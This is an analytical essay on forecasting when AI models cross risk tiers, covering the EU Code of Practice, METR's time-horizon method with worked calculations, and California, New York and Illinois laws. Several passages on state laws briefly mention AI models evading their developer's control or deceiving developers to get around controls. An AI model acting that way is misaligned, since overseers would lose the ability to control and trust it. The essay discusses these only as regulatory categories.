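Signatories must log every change to their frameworks, so an official who keeps the old versions can compare a company's estimates from successive years to see whether the date is getting closer or moving further away. From the March draft onward, companies do not have to make this comparison themselves, but the AI Office could.

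### What evidence and decisions depend on it

A signatory must use "best efforts" to gather information for its timeline estimates by monitoring its models after release. The examples include user feedback, public leaderboards, tests by outside researchers, and searches of software repositories and known malware. These methods are good at showing that a model is more capable than the company thought. If hackers use Northgate's Tier 2 model to break into well-defended software, Northgate learns that Tier 3 is closer than its tests suggested, or that the model has already reached it.

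Monitoring, the Code's strongest evidence requirement, gives a company much less information about models it has not trained yet. To anticipate those models, the company would want data on trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The Code lists forecasts of these trends only as one of several optional ways to gather background information for a risk analysis, and does not link them to the timeline estimates.

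A company must have a tier above its current model, but it chooses the distance between tiers, which affects how useful its forecast is. If Northgate puts Tier 3 just above its current model, its estimate will be near and fairly easy to make. If it puts Tier 3 very far away, "not before 2030" might be accurate, but the AI Office would learn nothing about the dangers that could arise in between. Because companies now forecast only one step, a company that spaces its tiers widely also reveals less. Under the second draft, it would have had to date every step.

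Estimates can also affect what a company may do with a model. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. If it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will "soon" (which the drafters did not define) stop being acceptable, the company must take measures to keep them acceptable before it goes ahead. These include restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then assessing the risks again.

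Suppose that Northgate writes in January 2027 that it has a 35% chance of reaching Tier 3 by the end of September, and that its safeguards for Tier 3 will take a year to build. Its own framework now contains evidence that a model in development may soon pose unacceptable risks, and the AI Office could ask what Northgate intends to do about that. The question would be harder to ask if Northgate had written "between 2027 and 2031". The companies that forecast most precisely therefore expose themselves most to such questions, which gives them an incentive to be vague.

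This link between the estimate and the decision is also the best reason for having the estimate. The drafters removed the purpose of preparing safeguards in time from the forecasting clause, but it remains in the rule on proceeding. A regulator could argue that a company needs a useful estimate to follow that rule properly.

The Model Report also covers future development. In it, a signatory gives a high-level description of the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it plans. For a signatory's most capable models, an updated report is due at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a better one will go on the market within a month.

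The six-month outlook has no dates for tiers, but it can expose a careless estimate. If Northgate's Model Report describes a much larger training run that should greatly improve the model's ability to find software flaws, and its framework still puts Tier 3 in 2031, one of the two documents needs correcting. However, the outlook may arrive after launch, because the AI Office can agree to let a company submit an interim report at launch without the outlook and the full report up to 15 business days later.

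Readers outside the AI Office will probably see little of this. Signatories publish framework summaries only where necessary, and need not publish any if all their models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. EU confidentiality rules cover what they send to the AI Office. The Code's preamble allows for changes of plan, which is fair to a company that postpones a training run for good reasons. It also means that a missed date is not in itself a breach, and a company whose dates are always wrong can say that its plans changed. The obligation to state assumptions helps because an official can check whether the company had listed the assumption that failed.

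### Two answers from Northgate

In October 2026, Northgate has to write its estimate for cyber offence. Its best model is at Tier 2 and breaks into 2 of the 20 test programs. Its staff privately believe the distribution given above. Here is a minimal answer:

> We expect to have a model that exceeds Tier 2 between 2027 and 2031. This estimate is based on internal expertise and on public trends in AI capabilities. It assumes that recent progress continues. Progress in AI is difficult to predict, so the estimate is highly uncertain.

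And here is a full one:

> We put the chance of having a Tier 3 model, whether or not we release it, at 10% by the end of March 2027, 35% by the end of September 2027 and 70% by the end of March 2028. Our models' success rate on the test programs has doubled each year. If that continues, they will reach 5 out of 20 around February 2028. Our estimate is slightly earlier because our next training run, which ends in spring 2027, is larger than usual. We assume that we will not pause training and that the test programs will stay the same. Our starting point is uncertain, since a model that scored 2 out of 20 could easily have scored 1 or 3. If our next model breaks into 4 or more programs, we will bring the dates forward. In October 2025, we gave a 5% chance of having a Tier 3 model by now, and we do not have one.

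Both answers arguably comply. The minimal answer contains a time range, a justification, an assumption and an uncertainty, and it is consistent with what Northgate's staff believe. But Northgate could paste the same four sentences under each of the other three risks and change only the tier number.

An official who wanted to challenge the minimal answer could argue that the framework as a whole has to be "state-of-the-art", and that a five-year range is poor work by a company that has a distribution in its files. The official could add that a justification that would support any range equally well does not really support this one, and that signatories have agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request, so the official could ask how Northgate arrived at its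 range. Northgate would reply that the drafters dropped the requirement to give numbers where possible, and that it has provided every element on the list. I think Northgate has the better argument on the wording, and the official has the better one on the purpose.

The full answer goes beyond what the clause requires in two places. The promise to bring the dates forward if a model breaks into 4 programs is a milestone like those in the second draft, and the last paragraph contains the kind of check the drafters wanted in March 2025. Northgate can include both voluntarily in a few sentences. The training schedule is more sensitive, and Northgate would almost certainly remove it and the probabilities from any public summary. The summary might then read much the same whichever answer Northgate had written.

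Suppose that the spring model breaks into 6 programs, and Northgate keeps it for internal use. Northgate has now reached Tier 3. Under either answer, its estimate is out of date, and it has to define a Tier 4, estimate when it will get there and send the AI Office an updated framework with a changelog. An official with the full answer can see that Northgate had given only about a 10% chance to reaching Tier 3 at this time, and that its assumption of steady doubling failed, since the score tripled in half a year. The official would therefore have good reason to ask whether the Tier 4 estimate was also too late. An official with the minimal answer would find that Northgate had been right, because spring 2027 falls between 2027 and 2031.

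## How a timing estimate can be produced

The Code of Practice sets out what a timing estimate must contain but leaves the method to the company. Companies can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a starting point. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR also gives technical assistance to the AI Office, but the sample has no official status. In the November 2025 edition, METR added that it did not believe the sample was state-of-the-art, the standard the Code sets for frameworks.

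### METR's blank form

The August 2025 edition has a short section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". It opens with a purpose, which is to have the right safeguards in place in time. Below that is a form with blanks for:

- the probability that the developer will pass its current highest tier within some number of months
- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time this will take
- the justification, the underlying assumptions and the sources of uncertainty.

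A 10th percentile of 6 months means the developer sees a 10% chance of reaching the tier within 6 months. METR left the blanks unfilled. It wrote out the form only for cyber offence, and developers are supposed to repeat it for each of their other risks. The form is stricter than the Code because developers must state how sure they are. A range such as "between 2027 and 2031" would not be enough on its own.

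METR based an older edition on the Code's third draft. That edition's section "Our forecasting" had a separate form for each of the four compulsory risks, and each form concerned the tier at which the risk would become unacceptable without adequate safeguards, instead of the next tier up. The section also listed the imaginary developer's future work, which was to run experiments on how abilities grow with a model's size and computing power, compare each generation of its models with the last, and consult experts in a structured way. The August edition has neither the forms nor the list, which fits the shorter requirement in the final Code.

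By November, only the wording had changed. The phrase "our current highest risk tier" had become the highest tier "reached by any of our existing models". The new wording is closer to the Code, and it rules out a reading in which the developer forecasts when it will pass the last tier it has defined.

Neither the August nor the November edition shows how to turn evidence into a timing estimate. A footnote refers developers to four papers, two of which deal with expert judgement. Developers have roughly four methods: extending a trend, testing a model that is still in training, asking experts, or combining their forecasts with those of other developers.

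### Extending a measured trend

This method needs a test with a numerical score, a threshold on that score, and past results that grow at a fairly steady rate. The developer measures how far its best model is from the threshold and divides that distance by the rate of growth.

The best-known series of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR collects a couple of hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to complete them against the clock, or estimates how long they would take. A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

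1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

If the horizon doubles every *d* days, a model with a horizon of *h* is *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*) days away from a threshold of *H*. Anybody can do this calculation with public data, so an official at the AI Office can check a company's arithmetic or redo it with a different growth rate. But a company that reports only this calculation gives the official little new information.

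METR has used the same calculation in the other direction, to set an upper limit on what a company might soon be able to do. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked that the model fitted the historical trend and extended the trend by six months. It then compared the predicted abilities with its threat models, which describe how an AI model could cause serious harm. A company could estimate timing by repeating the comparison for 12 and 18 months ahead.

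### A worked example: METR's AI research tier

The August sample includes a risk tier for models that automate AI research and development. A model reaches this tier if it can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine learning projects that take expert humans 8 hours or more. Suppose a developer's best model in August 2025 was as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. The threshold is 480 minutes, so the model's horizon is log₂(480 / 214) ≈ 1.17 doublings away.

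The date depends on the growth rate, and METR's fits differ a lot according to which models they include.

| Models in the fit | Days per doubling | Days from GPT-5 to 8 hours | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 | 103 | Mid-November 2025 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 152 | Early January 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 196 | 229 | Late March 2026 |

The round figure of seven months per doubling, which METR published in March 2025, would give April 2026.

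Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of almost 12 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The measured horizon of the best models therefore passed 8 hours between those two releases. The January estimate falls in that period, the November one is slightly early, and the March and April ones are one or two months late.

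That is a good result, but it partly depends on hindsight, because METR published this table in January 2026. In August 2025, METR had estimated GPT-5 at about 138 minutes, using an older set of tasks. Reaching 8 hours from there takes 1.80 doublings, so at seven months per doubling a forecaster would have predicted late August 2026, at least six months too late. A careful forecaster would have predicted an earlier date, since METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) said that progress might recently have been faster than the long-term trend.

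**Filling in the form.** The developer also needs percentiles. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so GPT-5 might already have been at the threshold on the day of the forecast. If the developer treats this as a 95% interval and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the distance to the threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.52 doublings:

- 10th percentile: 1.17 − 1.28 × 0.52 ≈ 0.50 doublings, or about 2 months at 131 days per doubling
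- 50th percentile: 1.17 doublings, or about 5 months
- 90th percentile: 1.17 + 1.28 × 0.52 ≈ 1.83 doublings, or about 8 months.

This range is still too narrow because it includes only the uncertainty about GPT-5's starting point. The choice of growth rate alone moves the middle estimate by four months.

The trend follows the most capable public models from any company, but the Code concerns when one particular company will have a model, so the date needs adjusting. A developer that usually trails the leaders by six months should add about six months. It should also subtract the time between finishing a model and releasing it, because the Code covers models that stay inside the company. Finally, a company trains models one at a time, so it will cross a threshold only when its next sufficiently capable model is ready. If the trend gives early January and that model is due in March, the estimate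 should be March.

METR's suite only approximates the tier. It includes software and cybersecurity tasks as well as machine learning, and its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, while real projects are messier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the performance of AI agents drops substantially when METR scores their work holistically instead of with an algorithm. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people who attempt the tasks have less background knowledge than a professional who does similar work every day. Both points suggest that models will reach the real tier later than they reach an 8-hour time horizon on METR's suite.

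However, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can now recreate, without seeing the original code, some complex programs that would take humans weeks. So a model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task.

A model also reaches the tier if it more than doubles the speed at which machine learning researchers work, which the time horizon does not capture. This speedup is also hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now use AI agents to work on several tasks at once, which complicates measurements based on how long each task takes. A company that forecasts only the 8-hour condition could miss a model that reaches the tier by speeding up researchers.

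The forecast also depends heavily on the 50% in the definition. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only a little over one hour at 80%. If METR had used 80% in its tier, Opus 4.6 would have been nearly three doublings short of it, or about a year at 131 days per doubling. A company can therefore move its forecast by a year by choosing a different success rate for its tiers.

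### Testing a partly trained model

A developer that is already training its next model can test it along the way and project the results to the end of the run.

In October 2026, Northgate gave itself a 10% chance of having a Tier 3 model by the end of March 2027. Suppose it then tests the model it is training at a quarter of the planned effective compute and again at half. The model breaks into 3 of the 20 well-defended programs in the first test and 4 in the second. One doubling of effective compute remains. If each doubling adds one program, the finished model will break into 5, which is the threshold for Tier 3. If each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor, the finished model will score 16/3, or slightly above 5. Either way, Northgate should raise its estimate a lot, and it can get the expected date from its training schedule.

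These tests concern the model that may cross the threshold, so Northgate doesn't need to know how the rest of the industry is doing. They also rely on information that only the company has. An estimate that reports these tests is more useful to the AI Office than one that repeats a public trend.

But it is easy to read too much into these scores. If the model has a 20% chance of success on each program, its score out of 20 has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8, so the increase from 3 to 4 could easily be due to chance. Northgate can reduce the noise by using more programs and, to some extent, by running more attempts at each one.

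A model also tends to look weaker in mid-training than it will when finished. Near the end, developers usually do much of the work that makes a model good at using tools and following through on long tasks, and this can improve it more than the remaining computation does. Northgate would have to estimate that gain from its earlier models. If fine-tuning and better tools added two programs last time, a projection of 5 should probably be 6 or 7.

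The tests also come late. If training takes four months, a test at the halfway point gives Northgate about two months of warning, which might be enough to set up customer vetting but not to rebuild a data centre's security. For earlier warning, the developer can train a series of small models and work out how their abilities grow with size and computing power, as METR suggested in the older sample. However, this requires a much longer extrapolation, and small models may score zero on the tests that matter.

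In the same edition, METR sketched a "pre-scaleup safety case". Before scaling up a model, the developer would give an outside body evidence that a certain amount of further scaling will not take the model past a threshold for which the developer lacks adequate security. The developer could state that amount in computing power or in calendar time. An amount given in calendar time is nearly a timing estimate, such as "we will not reach Tier 3 before September". The outside body would have a fixed number of days to comment, but its comments would not bind the developer.

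### Asking experts

Some evidence about timing does not appear in test scores. Northgate's engineers, for example, may know that a new data centre is running late or that a promising technique has failed twice. Experts can weigh such facts and judge whether passing a test would amount to reaching the tier.

A reasonable procedure starts by defining a precise event, such as "Northgate will have a model that breaks into at least 5 of the 20 programs by the end of September 2027". Northgate would give everybody the same test results and have each person write down a probability and a reason before any discussion, because otherwise the most senior person tends to set the answer. The group would then compare reasons, and people could revise their numbers privately.

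The method depends on calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to using Bayesian networks, a kind of risk model that links causes and effects through probabilities. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, although the Code requires it. It deals with the probability of harm, not the date a capability will arrive, but the experts' track record is a problem for both. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but there is no comparable record of AI models crossing into Tier 3.

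A company can build a track record for its experts' forecasts by asking them about results that will be known soon. Before each round of tests, Northgate could ask its experts for a range that they are 80% sure will contain the score. If only 4 of the next 10 scores fall inside the ranges, the experts are overconfident, and Northgate should widen their longer-term estimates. The informal forecasts of test results that Anthropic introduced in 2024 could serve this purpose if the company recorded how often they were right.

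Choosing whom to ask is also difficult. Employees know the training schedule, but an early date might cost their employer money or invite questions from a regulator. Outsiders have less at stake but know less. Northgate could ask both groups and report their answers separately, since a large gap between them would be useful information for the AI Office. It should also ask what evidence each answer is based on. If ten experts have all looked at the same METR chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart itself.

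### Combining several developers' forecasts

Signatories may also draw on joint forecasts, which the Commission's taskforce has discussed. Combining forecasts takes simple arithmetic, but the result depends on which question the combined forecast is meant to answer.

Suppose five firms each state their own chance of crossing a given threshold within a year as 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, respectively.

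- **The median is 20%.** This is what the middle firm expects.
- **The mean is 29%.** Multiplied by five, it gives the expected number of firms that will cross, which is 1.45.
- **The chance that at least one firm crosses is about 88%**, if the firms' chances are independent: 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.88.

Firms tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure would be below 88%. It can't be below 70%, because the most confident firm alone has a 70% chance.

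A government deciding whether to prepare for the first such model needs the last figure. If it sees only the median, it might conclude that the event is unlikely when it is very likely. The firm that said 5% has good reason to check its assumptions, because its answer is far from everyone else's.

The figures also differ in how easily one firm can distort them by misreporting. The chance that at least one firm crosses matters most to a government, and it is the easiest to distort. If the most confident firm had said 30% instead of 70%, that chance would fall from 88% to 71%, again assuming independence. The mean would fall to 21%, and the median would still be 20%.

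The main benefit of combining forecasts is that their errors can cancel out. If one firm's forecast is too early and another's is too late, a date between them is probably better than either. But the errors won't cancel if the firms share them. If five firms all extend the same public trend, their forecasts will be early or late together, and the combined forecast will look more reliable than it is.

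Combining estimates also requires the firms to answer the same question. Because each firm defines its own tiers, they would have to agree on a shared event, such as a model reaching a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on a named set of tasks, and estimate its probability in addition to making estimates for their own tiers. They would also have to use the same deadlines, and probably send their numbers to a neutral party so that competitors could not infer each other's plans.

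### Tiers that nobody can measure

All four methods require a clear definition of what counts as reaching the tier, and some tiers are too vague to provide one. In the August sample, METR left the harmful manipulation tier blank, with a note that a developer should define a measurable one. The older edition's definition referred to manipulating people at scale into harmful actions, but METR called it vague in a margin note and suggested making it more specific.

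Without a test for whether a model has reached a risk tier, the developer has no trend to extend and no way to check a partly trained model. Experts can still estimate a date, but each may have a different event in mind, and nobody will be able to score their estimates.

The sample's tier for chemical and biological weapons offers a partial solution. METR noted that the developers of three models, including Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, had applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because the models might have reached a comparable threshold. It then presumed that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks would reach the tier, unless later evidence showed otherwise. This gives the company a measurable threshold for the first tier but not for the next. A company that had already reached the first tier would need a further one, and METR suggested one for models that bring experts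 up to the level of a leading state weapons programme. It is hard to see what ordinary test could show that a model had done so.

OpenAI has a similar gap. In passages that Stelling and colleagues quote from its framework, OpenAI promises to keep developing threat models and to invest in rigorous capability tests for its "Research Categories". It can hardly estimate when its models will reach a threshold in those categories until the tests exist.

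The Code requires measurable tiers, so a signatory may be tempted to define them by something that is easy to measure but only loosely connected to the danger. METR's sample warns that benchmark scores have no clear mapping to real-world harm. A company could accurately forecast when its model will reach a certain score and still give the AI Office a poor idea of when the danger will arrive.

### Tests at their ceiling

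A test stops being useful when models can do nearly everything on it. In January 2026, METR's enlarged suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a human 8 hours or more. METR had timed humans on 5 of those 31, and the other 26 had estimated times. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR now labels any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

Close to the ceiling, small choices have large effects. Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it did very well on a handful of public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. A developer's forecast that the 8-hour threshold would be reached in early 2026 could therefore be correct only if the public tasks are counted.

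The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve METR fits. Models sometimes fail trivial tasks, and the curve flattens to allow for this, which pushes the 50% point towards long tasks, where METR has little data. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on every task under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%, which for Opus 4.6 would mean a little under 8 hours.

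Estimates of task length are another source of error. METR found that 80% of its estimated times were within a factor of four of the true value, so a task labelled 8 hours might take 2, or 32. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length is one way it ends up among the longest. METR's rough correction would cut the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut anywhere from zero to 60%.

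Critics had raised related problems with the shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range of the best 2025 models. Because the topics of the tasks are public, it argued, a company could inflate its score by training on similar material, even by accident. A main author of the original time-horizon research wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. He still stood by the core results, and METR's modelling analysis found that reasonable alternative modelling choices mostly give results within its published intervals, though those intervals are very wide.

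The ceiling matters most for a company that has already reached the 8-hour tier, because the Code then requires it to define a higher tier and forecast when it will get there. If the company sets that tier at a working month, or 167 hours, it is 3.8 doublings away from 12 hours in February 2026. METR's three growth rates give dates of January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. The choice of rate moved the 8-hour estimate by four months, but it moves this one by more than a year, and the current suite could not confirm that the company had reached the tier.

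The shape of the trend also starts to matter over that distance. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than straight-line or hyperbolic growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, disputes that the data can show which shape is right. The difference is small over 1.17 doublings, but over 3.8, a trend that gradually speeds up would reach the threshold well before any of the three dates.

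A developer that has exhausted its tests can still report that it cannot rule out a higher tier. Several did so about new models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while others reported that models had triggered early-warning alerts. Such a statement is honest, but it describes an existing model and does not estimate when a later one might reach the higher tier.

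### Sudden gains from new training methods

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. If researchers find a much better way to train models, the old growth rate stops being a guide, and METR's figures suggest that something like this has already happened once. The doubling time is 196 days when measured since 2019 but 89 days when measured since 2024. A forecaster who extended the older trend from the start of 2024 would have underestimated new models by more with every release.

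Testing a partly trained model detects a new technique only after the company has used it in a large training run, when there may be a few weeks left. Experts inside the company might know about it earlier, but they would have to guess whether a technique that works on small models will work on large ones, and such guesses are often wrong. Combining forecasts gives little protection, because a successful technique tends to spread and would bring every company's date forward at about the same time.

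METR justified the AI research tier by the possibility that a model in this tier could start a self-reinforcing cycle, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If that is right, reaching this tier makes the past growth rate a worse guide to when models will reach every later tier, including the ones for cyberattacks and weapons. A company that forecasts each risk separately could miss this effect.

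A company can't reliably predict when a discovery will happen, but it can show how much one would change its estimate. In the worked example, halving the doubling time from 131 to 65 days would move the 8-hour date from early January 2026 to late October 2025. Northgate could publish both dates, along with its probability that growth will speed up that much. It could also name the result that would make it switch to the earlier date, such as two models in a row scoring far above the trend.

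## What US state laws ask developers to report

METR's form for a timing estimate follows the EU's Code of Practice, and a developer subject only to US law could leave the estimate out. Three states have laws on the most capable AI models: California since September 2025, New York since December 2025 and Illinois since July 2026. None requires a developer to estimate when it will reach a higher threshold. They require developers to publish their thresholds and to report on models they already have. A developer that publishes a forecast anyway can be fined if the forecast is misleading.

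### Who the laws cover

Most of the wording comes from California's law, SB 53. New York's original RAISE Act required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol". An amendment replaced that term with California's "frontier AI framework", according to a law firm's comparison, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

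All three laws apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model belongs in its strictest class. The main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If Northgate had revenue of $400 million, it would have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it would not need a framework or any thresholds.

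The laws apply to every developer that meets these conditions, while the Code applies only to companies that sign it. Meta, which refused to sign, would have to publish its thresholds in the US if it trained a large enough model, but it has not committed to telling anyone when it expects to reach them.

The laws also cover fewer dangers than the Code. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

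- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition has no separate category for harmful manipulation, which EU signatories must assess. It probably also excludes a cyberattack that criminals direct step by step with a model's help. The definition and the EU provision both use the word "foreseeable," but in the definition it describes the harm, while the EU provision requires the company to foresee when it will have the model.

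### What the published framework must contain

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, these are:

- the standards and best practices it uses
- its thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies as a result of its assessments
- its reviews before it launches a model or uses it extensively inside the company
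- its use of outside assessors
- the way it updates the framework
- its security for unreleased weights
- its response to serious incidents
- its internal governance
- the risks from its own use of its models.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also covers the ten subjects, but without the "in detail" requirement. The Illinois framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

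The clause on thresholds, where a forecast would naturally go, is about present capabilities. A developer must describe how it assesses whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", using thresholds that "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Tiers are therefore optional, and the thresholds don't have to be measurable or above what the developer's best model can already do. Northgate could publish a single threshold, reach it and have nothing left to forecast, whereas the Code would require it to define another tier.

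| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Required, tiers optional | Required, tiers optional | Required, tiers optional |
| Date for the next tier | Estimate required | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Framework review | At least every 12 months | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
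| Models in internal use | Timing estimate covers them | Risk summary every 3 months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Outside checks | Evaluators test models, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |

### The provisions closest to a forecast

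The summaries of risk from internal use can give a state some warning without anybody making a forecast. Suppose Northgate finishes a Tier 3 model in April 2027, lets its staff use it, and launches it in October. California's Office of Emergency Services could learn about the model from a summary in July, three months before customers get it.

However, few people would see this warning. In all three states the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. New York's law expressly allows the office that receives the summaries to share them with other government bodies. California's and Illinois's clauses on sharing information cover incident reports (and, in California, reports from employees) but don't mention these summaries. A summary may also omit the danger outsiders care about most, because it concerns the risk from Northgate's own use of the model. It could describe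 in detail whether the model might evade its overseers but leave out what criminals could do with it after October.

The yearly review of the framework could also help anyone who wants to score old forecasts, by creating a public record of changed thresholds. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. If Northgate raised its Tier 3 threshold from 5 programs to 8 just before a model broke into 6, the public would see both the change and the justification. EU signatories must also log such changes, but the log goes to the AI Office.

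Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether Northgate did what it promised in its framework, so they have no reason to look for a forecast unless Northgate wrote one. A company can comply fully with a framework that contains no forecast.

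State laws mostly require incident reports after harm has occurred. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy Northgate's Tier 3 model without triggering this duty. Developers must report one kind of incident even if no harm has occurred: a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

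California's legislators refer in their findings to a need to "alert policymakers and the public" to serious risks from the most advanced systems. But when they explain incident reporting, they describe a government that responds "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", and most of the law's reporting duties fit that description.

### What a state learns from a threshold without a date

State officials can learn from a published threshold what to prepare for, but not how soon. If Northgate's framework puts Tier 3 at 5 of 20 well-defended programs, officials know which kind of software would be at risk and what Northgate promises to do when a model reaches that tier, but not whether that is six months or three years away.

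Officials could try to estimate when a developer will reach a higher risk tier from its published reports. A large developer must publish a transparency report when it launches a model, including summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Suppose Northgate's reports show that its best model broke into 1 program in October 2025 and 2 in October 2026. An official who assumed that the number would keep doubling each year would estimate about February 2028, the same date that Northgate's own staff started from.

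The staff then chose a slightly earlier date because of the large training run that ends in spring 2027, which none of the three laws requires Northgate to reveal. The official's calculation also works only if Northgate publishes its scores. The laws require summaries of results, so it might be enough for Northgate to write "the model did not reach our threshold", which would be true of a score of 0 or 4.

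Stelling and colleagues found that the commitments in twelve published frameworks were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide or tell whether it had kept them. They also calculated that a company could score 54% on their criteria, three times the median, by adopting the best practices of all its peers. Companies are therefore vague largely by choice, and state law gives them little reason to be more specific.

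### Could a developer be liable for a bad forecast?

All three laws forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about their management of that risk. They exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

The ban on such statements seems to cover forecasts, though a defendant could argue otherwise, because the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computation and a forecast usually concerns a model that nobody has trained yet. But the ban also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a developer that plans its safeguards around a forecast date is surely describing that management when it publishes the date.

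If forecasts do count, a developer is not liable just because its forecast was wrong. For example, if Northgate publishes a 10% chance of having a Tier 3 model by the end of March 2027, with its reasons, and then has one by that date, the exemption should protect the estimate as long as Northgate believed it and could defend it.

If Northgate believes the chance is 40% but publishes 10% to avoid alarming anyone, the forecast fails the good-faith condition, and the difference is probably large enough to be material. A careless forecast is harder to judge. If Northgate's managers sincerely expected Tier 3 in 2035 because nobody had shown them the test scores, they acted in good faith. But the exemption also requires the statement to be reasonable, so they could still be liable.

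Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are subject to them. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The three laws don't remove duties under other laws, so a forecast that misled investors or customers might still break one of those laws.

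An attorney general would also have to find out what Northgate really believed, and two provisions help. Under all three laws, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois is better placed because its yearly audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could reasonably compare a published forecast with the internal one.

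A developer can also break the law by failing to follow its own framework. If Northgate promises to update its estimates after every round of tests and then stops, it can be fined even if every estimate it published was right. Northgate could drop the promise by publishing a new version of the framework with a justification. A company would take on the same risk if its framework today included Anthropic's 2023 promise to forecast its models' capabilities before each training run. A missed date is different, because "we expect a Tier 3 model in September" is an expectation, not a promise.

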